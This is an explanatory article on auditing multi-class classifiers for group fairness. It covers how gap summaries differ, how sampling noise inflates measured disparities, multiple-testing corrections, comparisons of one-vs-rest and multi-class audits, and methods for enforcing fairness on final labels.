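Using the maximum gap as the score protects the group with the worst gap, because good results elsewhere can't offset it. Grazioso and colleagues use the maximum for all their metrics. They cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle of justice, under which a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group.

But Rawls's principle concerns how well off the worst-off group is, not how far it lies behind the others, so Han and colleagues match it with the lowest score of any group rather than the largest gap. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. If a classifier's recall falls from 90% to 60% in one group and stays at 60% in the other, the gap disappears but nobody is better off. Han and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of an occupation classifier. For paralegals, one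 version had smaller gaps by both gender and economic status, but its recall was substantially lower in all four groups.

The maximum also doesn't reflect how many people the gap affects. In the biography data, a gap of 0.28 counts the same among rappers as among professors, even though there are 84 times as many professors. Weighting by class size fixes this, as does Sabato and colleagues' measure, which is the share of people treated differently.

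*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with weighting each group's gap by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule doesn't protect any group that makes up less than 1% of the population, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The rule also discourages data collection, because adding members of a badly served group increases that group's weight and can turn a pass into a fail. Both problems also apply to small classes. Rappers are 0.35% of the biographies, so a classifier could recognize every male rapper and no female ones and add only 0.0035 to the weighted score.

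The mean gives every class the same weight and lets many small improvements make up for one large gap. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) chose the root mean square for the biography data because they cared more about reducing large gaps. They also reported the maximum to show the worst case.

### Does the choice change which classifier looks fairest?

The choice of summary can change which classifier looks fairer, as Classifiers 1 and 2 show, but experimental evidence of this is limited. Romanov and colleagues give a small example from the Adult data. One version of their method for reducing bias raised the root mean square of the racial recall gaps from 0.120 to 0.121 but lowered the maximum from 0.148 to 0.145. Whether the method helped therefore depends on the summary, although differences this small could easily be noise. Adult also has only two classes,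 which limits how far the summaries can diverge.

Han and colleagues' main experiment is about a different choice. They compared four methods for reducing bias on the biography data. Each method can give up more or less accuracy in exchange for fairness, so a researcher has to pick one version of each before comparing them. Han and colleagues tried seven rules for picking, such as "the most accurate version" or "the fairest version that loses at most 5% in performance", and each method came first under at least one rule.

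They used the same summary throughout, adding up the gaps across groups and taking the root mean square across classes. The experiment therefore shows that rankings depend on how researchers select models, but it doesn't show how much rankings depend on the summary. Han and colleagues propose avoiding the selection problem by scoring each method's whole curve of accuracy against fairness, but this still requires a summary to measure fairness.

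### Why noise makes every summary too large

The strongest objection to class-wise measures is that they divide the data into small cells. Of the 221 rappers in Han and colleagues' training data, only two were women from less wealthy countries, and the test set is even smaller. In a cell of two people, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Random errors don't cancel out when gaps are combined across many classes, because each gap is an absolute value. Even if two groups have the same true recall in every class, chance will put one group ahead in some classes and the other ahead in others, and each difference counts as a positive gap.

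Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common summaries of performance across many groups. For the variance across groups, they also show how large the error is:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of σ² over the groups,

where σ² is the sampling variance of a group's rate. For recall, this is r(1 − r)/n, with r the true recall and n the number of people in the cell. When there are only two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the formula becomes

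expected squared gap = true squared gap + σ_a² + σ_b².

Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries they tested, including the maximum and the mean, overstated the true disparity. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. An auditor could therefore conclude that a classifier is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even when the true disparities are the same.

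Their paper is about many groups, but the same thing happens when an auditor combines gaps over many classes. Suppose true recall is 70% for both groups in all 28 classes, and the test data has 50 people from each group in each class. Each σ² is 0.21/50 = 0.0042, so the average squared gap is 0.0084 even though every true gap is zero. The root mean square gap is about 0.09 and the mean absolute gap is about 0.07. Under the normal approximation, the largest gap has a median of about 0.21.

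The maximum gap also tends to grow as classes are added, even if the cells stay the same size, because there are more chances for an extreme result. With three classes of 50 people per group, the median maximum would be only 0.12. A fixed tolerance, such as "no gap above 0.2", is therefore much harder to meet with 28 classes than with three. More data reduces the maximum slowly, and with 500 people in each cell instead of 50, the median for 28 classes would still be 0.065.

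### Subtracting the noise

To correct for the variance, Lum and colleagues estimate the average σ² and subtract it, reporting zero if the result is negative. The auditor can do the same with the mean squared gap before taking its square root. In the example with no true gaps, this would remove the 0.0084 on average.

The usual way to put an interval around a score like this is to bootstrap it, which means repeatedly resampling the test data and recalculating the score. Lum and colleagues found that this adds a second layer of noise, so they roughly double the correction subtracted from each bootstrap result. They tested this with 100 groups and 5,000 people, under four combinations of equal or unequal group sizes and performance. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did so in at most 15% of simulations with no correction, at most 68% with a single correction, and 93%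 to 99.7% with the double correction.

On the Adult data, the correction changed the conclusion. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in recall between racial groups and between age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data couldn't rule out equal recall.

The correction fails in the smallest cells, where the estimate of σ² is unreliable. If a cell contains one person, recall is 0% or 100%, the estimated σ² is zero, and the auditor subtracts nothing. The maximum has no equally simple correction formula, but an auditor can compare the observed maximum with what chance alone would produce. In the 28-class example, the largest gap would be below about 0.29 in 95% of audits with no true gaps, so a maximum of 0.28 would not be convincing evidence of unfairness.

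### Testing each gap

An auditor can test which individual gaps are too large to be due to chance, instead of correcting the summary. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose the method by group size. They use the normal approximation if the group and the rest of the population each include at least 30 people with each outcome. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

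They compared this test with a fixed tolerance of 0.1 on selection rates, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the tolerance in about half the splits but was not statistically significant in any. For a large group in Adult, the gap was within the tolerance but statistically significant. Significance shouldn't replace a judgment about the size of a gap, however, because even a trivial gap becomes significant with enough data.

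Some groups are too small for Ferrara and colleagues' test to detect even severe discrimination against them. If a classifier rejects 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for its disadvantage to be statistically significant.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such intervals into a score. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a classifier recognizes 42 of 50 people in one group and 28 of 50 in the other. The gap is 0.28, and a simple 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.45, so the excess is 0.11. The paper averages the excess over groups, but an auditor could also average it over classes.

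Noise alone now raises the score less than it raises a raw gap, but the score still depends on how much data the auditor has. With 25 people in each group and the same recalls, the excess would fall to 0.04, so a developer could get a better score just by testing on fewer people.

Himmelreich and colleagues require a classifier to meet a minimum standard in every group, rather than to perform equally across groups. They describe two tests that place the burden of proof differently. Their "optimist" considers the classifier fair unless the data shows that some group falls below the standard, while their "pessimist" considers it unfair until the data shows that every group exceeds it. If a classifier recognizes 35 of 50 people in a group, its recall is 70%, give or take about 11 points. With a standard of 65%, that result passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. The pessimist's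 test gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, because a smaller margin of error makes it easier to pass. But a classifier can pass with large gaps between groups as long as all of them are above the standard.

### Testing many gaps at once

An auditor who tests 28 classes at the usual 5% level has a 76% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when no real gaps exist. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, as Dentcheva and Tian do. With 28 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/28, or 0.0018. The gap between 42 and 28 out of 50 has a p-value of about 0.0022 in a chi-square test, so it narrowly misses significance. With cells of 50, the true gap would have to be about 0.36 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

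A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged gaps that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable rate q, and compare the i-th p-value with q × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its limit, and flag that gap and every one before it.

With q at 10%, the limit for the smallest of 28 p-values is 0.0036, so the procedure would flag the gap of 0.28. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this weaker guarantee is enough for flagging problems, because a false flag does less harm than wrongly certifying that a classifier performs well. An auditor who wants to certify a classifier needs the stricter guarantee.

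Recent work on auditing many groups has kept the procedure and changed the tests that feed into it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gets its p-values from a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines the procedure with four different tests in simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. It also points out that if no group has a true violation, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging at least one group.

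A correction cannot make up for too little data. If each group has 50 people in a class and the classifier mislabels 15 people in each group, those 15 errors are spread across 27 possible off-diagonal cells, an average of about half a person per cell. With counts this small, testing all 756 off-diagonal cells would find only the most extreme differences.

### Larger cells or more data

Many auditors leave out cells below a minimum size. This removes the noisiest estimates, but Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups from the audit can further marginalize them. A minimum of 50 also wouldn't solve the problem, since the example with a median maximum of 0.21 already meets it.

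An auditor can include every class by pooling them, for example by adding up the chi-square statistics for all 28 classes and running one test on the total. This test is good at detecting small gaps spread over many classes. If every class had a true gap of 0.1, the total would average about 61, above the threshold of 41, even though few or none of the individual gaps would pass a Bonferroni test. But the test can miss a single large gap. The gap of 0.28 contributes 9.3, and if the other 27 classes contribute only noise, the total averages about 36 and usually isn't significant. The pooled test also can't identify which classes are responsible. Averaging the signed gaps instead would be worse for the biography data, because positive and negative gaps would partly cancel out.

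An auditor who can query the classifier can choose whom to test next. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that picks the most informative queries for estimating the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups. Selection rates can be estimated from the classifier's predictions alone, but recall is harder to estimate because the auditor must find more people who truly belong to the rare class.

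Han and colleagues suggest publishing the confusion matrix for each group so readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer. For the biography data, the matrices for four groups would contain 3,136 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 40,000 entries in the test set. The matrices should contain counts rather than just percentages, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether a recall of 50% comes from two people or 2,000.

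## How far apart are one-vs-rest and multi-class audits on real data?

Two teams have compared binary and multi-class audits on real data, and both concluded that binary audits can hide serious bias. Grazioso and colleagues report binary scores up to 0.40 below the multi-class score, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, most of that shortfall comes from looking at the wrong class, training a different classifier, or averaging noisy results from very small groups, not from the information that one-vs-rest tables lose.

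### Three scores for each task

The first dataset is the three-class version of Adult that Grazioso and colleagues built from income and education. After they dropped incomplete records, 39% of people had low income and low education, 36% had low income and high education, and 25% had high income. They removed education from the inputs because it partly determines the class.

The second dataset already had three classes. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Predict Students' Dropout and Academic Success* (2021) covers 4,424 students in Portuguese higher education and records each student's status at the end of the course's normal length. Half had graduated, 32% had dropped out and 18% were still enrolled.

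Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They split each dataset into ten parts, or folds, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test set. They then averaged three scores over the ten folds:

- The multi-class score is the largest gap over all classes and all pairs of groups.
- The second score uses the same classifier but merges its labels into "this class or not" before measuring the gap (prediction binarization).
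- The third comes from a separate binary classifier, trained on merged classes (target binarization).

The table shows the first two scores for men and women in the Adult data:

| Metric | All classes | Low income, low education | Low income, high education | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.3228 | 0.0487 | 0.3228 | 0.2741 |
| Equalized odds | 0.3342 | 0.0914 | 0.3342 | 0.1778 |
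| Predictive parity | 0.0650 | 0.0375 | 0.0462 | 0.0388 |
| Accuracy parity | 0.0368 | 0.0163 | 0.0375 | 0.1248 |

The separately trained binary classifiers had demographic parity gaps of 0.0236, 0.3449 and 0.2611 for the same three questions.

The differences were larger for students grouped by both gender and international status. The multi-class predictive parity gap was 0.6331, but the binary classifier for "dropout or not" had a gap of 0.2349. Sometimes the binary classifier had the larger gap. The accuracy gap was 0.4037 for the binary classifier that predicted "enrolled or not" and 0.2428 over all classes.

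Grazioso and colleagues describe one-vs-rest methods as "optimistic filters" that usually under-report disparities, by up to 0.40. Their appendix contains three slightly larger shortfalls, all from a repeat of the student experiment with synthetic training examples added to balance the groups and classes. The largest was 0.4438, for conditional demographic parity on "enrolled or not". They conclude that audits of multi-class systems must use multi-class metrics, and have released FairMetrics, an open-source Python library that computes the metrics and reruns the experiments.

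### Where does the shortfall come from?

Three of the five metrics are demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and predictive parity, and for these the multi-class score is the largest of the one-vs-rest gaps. A one-vs-rest score therefore can't be higher than the multi-class score on the same predictions. These metrics account for 81 of the 135 comparisons between the first two scores, so it isn't surprising that under-reporting was so common.

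A one-vs-rest audit that checks every class also finds the largest gap, because it includes the class with the greatest disparity. The largest one-vs-rest gap in demographic parity equaled the multi-class score to four decimal places for Adult by sex, Adult by race and students by gender. Grazioso and colleagues say that the two approaches agree only in the "rare event" that the chosen class has the greatest disparity, but this applies to audits that check a single class.

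In those three cases, an auditor who skipped the worst class could have worked out its gap from the other two. Each group's selection rates add up to one, so with two groups and three classes, the largest gap is the sum of the other two. For Adult by sex, the two smaller gaps are 0.0487 and 0.2741, which add up to the largest gap, 0.3228.

The shortfall of almost 0.40 in predictive parity can be split into three parts by changing one thing at a time:

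| What the auditor measures | Gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier, "dropout or not" | 0.2349 | |
| Multi-class classifier, "dropout or not" | 0.3753 | 0.1404 |
| Multi-class classifier, worst single class ("enrolled") | 0.5281 | 0.1528 |
| Multi-class classifier, largest gap in each fold | 0.6331 | 0.1050 |

The first increase comes from auditing a different classifier, which seems to matter much less when the groups are large. In the Adult data, the scores of the binary classifiers and the binarized multi-class classifier never differed by more than 0.05 on the same question. For students grouped by gender alone, the difference was at most 0.021. It reached 0.18 only when the audit separated out international students, who make up 2.5% of the data.

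The second increase comes from choosing a class that doesn't have the largest gap, which an auditor avoids by checking all three.

The last increase happens because the multi-class score averages the largest gap in each fold, and different classes can have the largest gap in different folds. Small groups make this common. International men, for example, are 0.68% of the students, about 30 people, or three per fold. In a fold with three of them, the share who receive a given label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

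As a rough calculation, suppose the classifier gives the three labels to 50%, 32% and 18% of every group, so there is no true disparity. An auditor compares three international men with a group large enough to show those rates exactly. The largest of the three gaps would average 0.32 per fold, but no single label's gap would average more than 0.25. This difference of 0.07 is about the same as in the real data, where the multi-class demographic parity gap was 0.4837 and the largest one-vs-rest gap was 0.4140.

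The real scores also reflect other groups and perhaps true disparities, so this doesn't show that they are just noise. But a gap of 0.48 is much less alarming when 0.32 could come from chance.

Grazioso and colleagues could have avoided the discrepancy by pooling the predictions from all ten folds. Each student appears in exactly one test fold, so they could have calculated a single set of rates from all 30 international men instead of separate rates from about three per fold. The largest one-vs-rest gap and the multi-class score would then match exactly for demographic parity and predictive parity, although 30 people are still too few for a precise estimate.

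### Do any of the results show lost information?

Equalized odds is the metric to check, because the multi-class version compares every cell of the confusion matrix and the one-vs-rest version merges some of them. The table compares the multi-class score with the largest one-vs-rest score for the same classifier:

| Data and groups | Equalized odds, all cells | Largest one-vs-rest score | Shortfall |
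|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.000 |
| Adult, race | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.004 |
| Students, gender | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.032 |
| Students, international status | 0.416 | 0.263 | 0.153 |
| Students, both | 0.614 | 0.446 | 0.168 |

The shortfall is at most 0.032 when the groups are reasonably large. It exceeds 0.15 only when international students form their own groups, and averaging over folds inflates it there too. If international men were in the "still enrolled" class at the same rate as other students, about five of the 30 would be in it, so at least half the folds would have none. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates a gap when a cell is empty.

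Even the shortfall of 0.032 for gender could be due to chance. A test fold contains about 79 enrolled students, of whom perhaps 28 are men. Suppose the classifier recognizes 40% of the enrolled students of each sex and divides its errors evenly between the other two labels. Chance alone would then produce an average recall gap of about 0.09, and the largest gap among all three labels would average about 0.13. Comparing only recall would therefore produce an average shortfall of about 0.04, even though the classifier's true rates are the same for men and women.

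After Grazioso and colleagues added synthetic training examples, the equalized odds gap for gender and international status rose to 0.9003, while the largest one-vs-rest score was 0.6646. A gap of 90 percentage points in an average fold is less surprising when a cell contains only one or two people, because its rates are often 0% or 100%. The synthetic examples went only into the training data, so they didn't make the test groups any larger.

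These experiments therefore provide little evidence that a real classifier produces large differences in error types between groups whose one-vs-rest tables match, as in Groups A and B of the triage example. They don't rule it out, because the worst-gap score is poorly suited to detecting such differences. In the Adult data, the gap of 0.334 between men and women matches a one-vs-rest score exactly, almost certainly because it is a gap in recall. The groups could also differ by 20 or 30 percentage points in how their errors are divided among the wrong classes without changing either score. Each group's full confusion matrix would show whether they do, but the paper doesn't include them.

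The distortion in large groups is clearest for accuracy. For "high income or not", the accuracy gap between white and non-white people was 0.0636, about twice the three-class gap of 0.0309. For combinations of sex and race, the gap was 0.1503, compared with 0.0643 for three classes. As with the accuracy gap between men and women, the problem comes from reading a single table.

For "enrolled or not", by contrast, most of the overstatement came from training a separate binary classifier. Grazioso and colleagues point out that this classifier favored the majority, recognizing 92% of the other students but only 42% of those still enrolled. When they evaluated the multi-class classifier on the same two labels, the accuracy gap was 0.2808. Training a different classifier therefore accounts for 0.12 of the 0.16 overstatement, and merging the labels for only 0.04.

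### An earlier test on shoppers, social media users and basketball players

In 2024, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca compared binary and multi-class audits of systems that predict users' characteristics. They used two graph neural networks, CatGCN and RHGN, which learn from links such as a user's clicks on products or follows of other people. The sensitive attribute was always age.

| Dataset | Users | What the model predicts | Classes | How they become two | Age groups |
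|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (shopping) | 166,958 | Spending grade | 3 | Middle and high merged | 7 |
| JD (shopping) | 38,322 | Spending level | 4 | Upper three merged | 5 |
| Pokec (social network) | 13,504 | Field of work | 5 | All but the largest merged | 5 |
| NBA (basketball) | 403 | Salary | 3 | Lower two merged | 3 |

The first comparison kept two classes and changed only the number of age groups, across 32 combinations of dataset, model and metric. With two age groups, the audit found 15 combinations fair. In 14 of those, at least one age group stood out when the researchers used the original groups. This is evidence against merging groups, which is a separate problem from merging classes.

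One of the paper's examples also shows how much the binary gap depends on how groups are merged. In the Alibaba data, RHGN predicted middle or high spending for 81% of the first age group and 89% of the fifth. The paper places the first group in the advantaged half, which has a rate of 0.887, and the fifth in the disadvantaged half, which has a rate of 0.797. But those two rates match unweighted averages of the age groups' rates, so a group with 0.01% of the users counts as much as one with 31%. Weighting each group by its size would give rates of about 0.88 and 0.87, and the binary gap would almost disappear.

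The second comparison kept the original age groups and split the merged classes. Here the researchers compared 24 combinations:

| Result of splitting the classes | Combinations |
|---|---|
| An audit that found no unfairness now found some | 4 |
| The merged class looked advantaged, but one or more classes within it looked disadvantaged | 18 |
| An audit that found unfairness no longer did | 1 |
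| No difference | 1 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Purificato and colleagues judged the results from charts of average scores, without the significance tests they had used in the first comparison. They also trained separate models for the merged and original classes, so the two audits describe different classifiers, as in the student data. Predicting the original classes was much harder. On Pokec, CatGCN's accuracy was 81% with two classes and 45% with five.

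Splitting a merged label can't by itself cause some of the reported reversals. With CatGCN, the "middle or high" label looked advantaged for one age group in the Alibaba data, but "middle" and "high" each looked disadvantaged. On a single set of predictions, the share of people labeled "middle or high" is the sum of the two separate shares, so an age group with lower shares than another for both labels must also have a lower combined share. The reversal must come from retraining the model, or from comparing the classes with each other instead of comparing age groups within each class.

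The researchers left "overall accuracy equality" out of the second comparison because they expected it to give the same results before and after the split. Their formula sums a group's recalls, although Grazioso and colleagues quote it as a sum of precisions. But the sum of recalls changes when classes merge, since its maximum falls from 3 with three classes to 2 with two.

Purificato and colleagues also recalculated some binary gaps without taking absolute values. On the Alibaba data, the equal opportunity gap was 0.139 for CatGCN and −0.133 for RHGN. An ordinary audit would report nearly the same gap for both models, even though they disadvantage opposite age groups.

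### What would a better test need?

Both studies use at most five classes, so the one-vs-rest tables leave far less undetermined than they would with the 28 classes in the biography data, which neither study used. Those 28 classes are real occupations, but many of them would have few women or few men.

Datasets with more than two natural classes are scarce, and researchers often construct the classes themselves. Zhang and colleagues created a four-class task from celebrity photographs by combining two labels, whether the person is smiling and whether they have a big nose. They also divided incomes into five ranges. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) tests classifiers on six datasets, only two of which have more than two classes.

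Invented classes can determine the result of an audit. In the three-class Adult data, the largest selection-rate gap between men and women is for the class "low income, high education", which exists only because Grazioso and colleagues split the lower earners by education. A different split could produce a different gap, and nobody uses these three classes to make decisions about people.

Larger datasets would solve the problem of tiny groups. Alghamdi and colleagues tested their method on about 1.4 million people who took Brazil's national high school exam in 2020. A group with the same share of that data as the international men have of the student data (0.68%) would have about 9,500 members instead of 30. The classes would still be artificial, because researchers have to divide the exam scores into ranges.

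The two studies also tested no language models, only random forests and two graph neural networks. A language model that sorts text into dozens of categories might confuse them very differently from a random forest with three categories.

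## Does making each binary classifier fair make the combined classifier fair?

Auditors use one-vs-rest to check classifiers, and developers use it to build them. The developer trains one scorer per class to rate how well a person fits that class rather than any of the others, and each person gets the label with the highest score. Adding a cut-off turns each scorer into a binary classifier. Developers already have many methods for making binary classifiers fair, but making each one fair separately does not guarantee that the final labels are fair, even for demographic parity.

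This is consistent with the earlier result that a full set of one-vs-rest tables determines the multi-class demographic parity gap, because those tables use each person's final label. A scorer produces a yes or no before the classifier compares the scores, and a person can get a yes from several scorers or from none.

### Fair scorers can produce unfair labels

Suppose a triage system gives these scores to two groups:

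| | Emergency score | Urgent score | Routine score | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first half | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Emergency |
| Group 1, second half | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Routine |
| Group 2, first half | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Emergency |
| Group 2, second half | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Urgent |

Each score has the same distribution in both groups. For example, half of each group has an urgent score of 0.8 and the other half has 0.3. Any cut-off on any single score therefore selects the same share of each group, so all three binary classifiers satisfy demographic parity. But the combined classifier labels half of Group 1 and none of Group 2 "routine", and half of Group 2 and none of Group 1 "urgent", a gap of 50 percentage points for each label.

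The final label depends on how the scores vary together. In Group 1, patients with a high urgent score have an even higher emergency score, so the combined classifier never labels anyone "urgent". In Group 2, patients with a high urgent score have a low emergency score, so the classifier labels them "urgent".

Criteria that use the true class have the same problem. If all these patients are truly urgent, the urgent scorer with a cut-off of 0.5 correctly classifies half of them in each group, and each of the other two scorers gives false positives for half. The binary classifiers satisfy equalized odds, but the combined classifier's recall for urgent patients is zero in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2.

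Using probabilities that add up to one doesn't help either. In the next example, each row describes a third of a group:

| | Emergency | Urgent | Routine | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Emergency |
| Group 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | Urgent |
| Group 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Routine |
| Group 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 | Emergency |
| Group 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Emergency |
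| Group 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Urgent |

Every column again contains the same numbers in both groups, but a third of Group 1 gets "routine" and nobody in Group 2 does. This couldn't happen with two classes, because the second probability is one minus the first, so picking the larger one is the same as applying a cut-off of 0.5 to either.

Fair final labels don't require fair scorers, either. If two groups have identical scores and every score in one group is halved, each person's highest score still belongs to the same class. The final labels therefore don't change, but a cut-off of 0.5 now selects nobody in the group with halved scores.

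Denis and colleagues say they constrain the final choice directly because it depends on which score is highest, whereas an earlier method imposed fairness on each component of the score. A developer can still use one-vs-rest scorers, as long as the constraints apply to the label chosen by comparing their scores. Rouzot and colleagues train all the scorers together, with fairness constraints on the final label.

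### Reassigning labels at random

The simplest way to constrain the final choice is to leave the classifier alone and change some of its labels afterwards. Putzel and Lee's method needs only each person's group, true class and predicted class, so it works even if the developer can't see inside the classifier. It has six steps:

1. For each group, estimate the classifier's confusion matrix and the share of people in each class.
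2. Define the unknowns. Let t_lk be the probability of changing label l to label k, with a separate set of these probabilities for each group. Two groups need 18 of them for three classes and 50 for five.
3. Write the new confusion matrix in terms of the unknowns. If members of class j used to receive label l at rate a_jl, they now receive label k at the rate a_j1 t_1k + a_j2 t_2k + … + a_jK t_Kk.
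4. Write the fairness criterion as equations. For multi-class equalized odds, each of these new rates must be the same in every group.
5. Find the probabilities that satisfy the equations and produce the fewest errors. The unknowns are only ever added together, never multiplied by each other, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.
6. For each new person, draw the final label at random, using the probabilities for that person's group and original label.

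The random draw is essential because a developer who always chose the most probable label would lose the fairness guarantee and might get the original labels back.

Reassignment can also achieve equality by making the classifier worse for one group. Suppose the classes are the same size, and the classifier recognizes 90% of every class in Group 1 and 70% in Group 2, with its errors split evenly among the wrong labels. No reassignment can raise Group 2's average recall above 70%, because reassignment adds no information about anyone's true class. To make the matrices match, the program can randomly change about 24% of Group 1's labels, which lowers Group 1's recall to 70% without helping anyone in Group 2.

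Putzel and Lee tested the method on 117 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 people and three classes. On each dataset, they tried every combination of four fairness criteria and two definitions of "fewest errors", for a total of 936 adjustments. One definition counted every error equally, and the other gave more weight to errors on rare combinations of class and group.

With equal weights, 30% of the solutions stopped using at least one label, compared with 0.2% when rare combinations counted for more. If a class contains 2% of people, never predicting it adds at most two percentage points to the error rate, so the program may drop it to make the equations easier to satisfy. Giving rare combinations more weight protects rare classes but lowers overall accuracy. In the simulations with three groups, accuracy was 11 points lower than with equal weights, and average recall was 12 points higher.

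The method also needs a lot of data. On four real datasets, Putzel and Lee enforced equality of the whole matrix with the second definition. They measured the result first on the data they had used to choose the probabilities, and then on people they had held out. The disparity here is the average difference between the groups' matrices, cell by cell:

| What the classifier predicts | People | Accuracy before | After, same data | After, new data | Disparity before | After, new data |
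|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 22,406 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the data used for the adjustment, the disparity fell to zero every time, as the equations require. On new data, it fell only for the largest of the four datasets, and the classifier lost accuracy on all of them. A developer who checked only the data used for the adjustment would have thought that it eliminated the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy.

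### Shifting the scores instead

Other methods adjust the classifier's probabilities before it picks a label. Denis and colleagues derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies multi-class demographic parity for two groups. When the groups are the same size, their classifier subtracts a fixed amount b_k from the probability of class k in one group, adds the same amount in the other, and picks the class with the highest result.

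Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 50% probability of belonging in the premium tier, 40% for standard credit and 10% for refusal. If the shift for "premium" is 12 points and the other shifts are zero, "premium" scores 38 in one group, so the applicant gets standard credit, and 62 in the other, so the applicant gets a premium line. The method has to set all the shifts together, because each applicant who loses one label gains another. It also requires knowing each applicant's group.

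Alghamdi and colleagues' method, FairProjection, multiplies the class probabilities by group-dependent factors instead of adding to them, and it covers more criteria. Denis and colleagues write that FairProjection seemed to fall short of exact parity in their experiments. In 2024, Xian and Zhao introduced LinearPost. Like Putzel and Lee's method, it solves a linear program, but it uses the solution to adjust scores. It can enforce demographic parity, class-wise recall parity or equalized odds.

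### Building the constraints into training

Developers who can retrain the classifier can apply the constraints during training. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* extends a binary method that works like a game between a "learner" and an "auditor". The learner trains a classifier. The auditor measures how badly the classifier violates each fairness constraint and raises the penalties for the worst violations. The algorithm then scores every possible label for each training example, using both the true label and the penalties, and may replace the true label with one that scores higher. The learner trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

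The final classifier is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each person, it picks one of them at random and uses its label.

The first version of the paper constrained only how often the classifier assigned one chosen "favorable" label. The revised version constrains every label and can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. When class mixes differ between groups, a useful classifier can rarely satisfy both exactly, so in practice the method reduces violations without eliminating them.

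The researchers tested it on seven multi-class datasets with at most six classes. They include contraceptive choices among women in Indonesia, drug use, law school admission scores and crime rates in American communities. One dataset isn't about people at all: it rates the quality of wine, with the type of wine as the "sensitive attribute". The table averages the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, over the seven datasets:

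| Constraint during training | Accuracy | Largest selection-rate gap | Largest recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 56.2% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Equalized odds | 57.5% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Both | 56.6% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

These average losses in accuracy are small, but some of the models had little accuracy to lose. On the wine data, the unadjusted model was right 45.4% of the time, compared with 45.3% for always guessing the most common quality grade. The largest relative improvement for logistic regression, a 79% cut in the selection-rate gap, came from adjusting this model.

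The paper reports fairness improvements of up to 92%, and its first version reported accuracy losses of up to 14%. The revised version's detailed results are less favorable. Compared with unadjusted multi-class models, the largest reduction in any gap was 87%, for a model that combined many decision trees to predict crime rates. Another tree-based model, which predicted contraceptive choices, fell from 99.6% accuracy to 79.0%. The 99.6% is suspicious because logistic regression reached only 61% on the same task. Information about the true classes may have leaked into the inputs.

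The results also can't show whether the method equalized each kind of error. Its constraints cover every cell of the confusion matrix, but the score for equalized odds averages the differences in recall and in the one-vs-rest false positive rate. This score, like the similar one Alghamdi and colleagues used, would be zero for Groups A and B in the original triage example. It also keeps the signs of the differences, so a lower recall in one group can cancel out a higher false positive rate.

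Putzel and Lee's method did badly in the same experiments. On the law school data, accuracy fell from 67% to 43% and the selection-rate gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. A small sample can't fully explain this, because the dataset has more than 20,000 people, about as many as the bar exam data on which the method had worked well.

### What does the best possible fair classifier look like?

If a fair classifier is inaccurate, the developer needs to know whether the fairness criterion or the method used to meet it is the cause. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a general formula for the most accurate classifier that violates a chosen criterion by no more than a given tolerance. The formula covers the same three criteria as LinearPost, and any other criterion that is a weighted sum of the cells in each group's confusion matrix.

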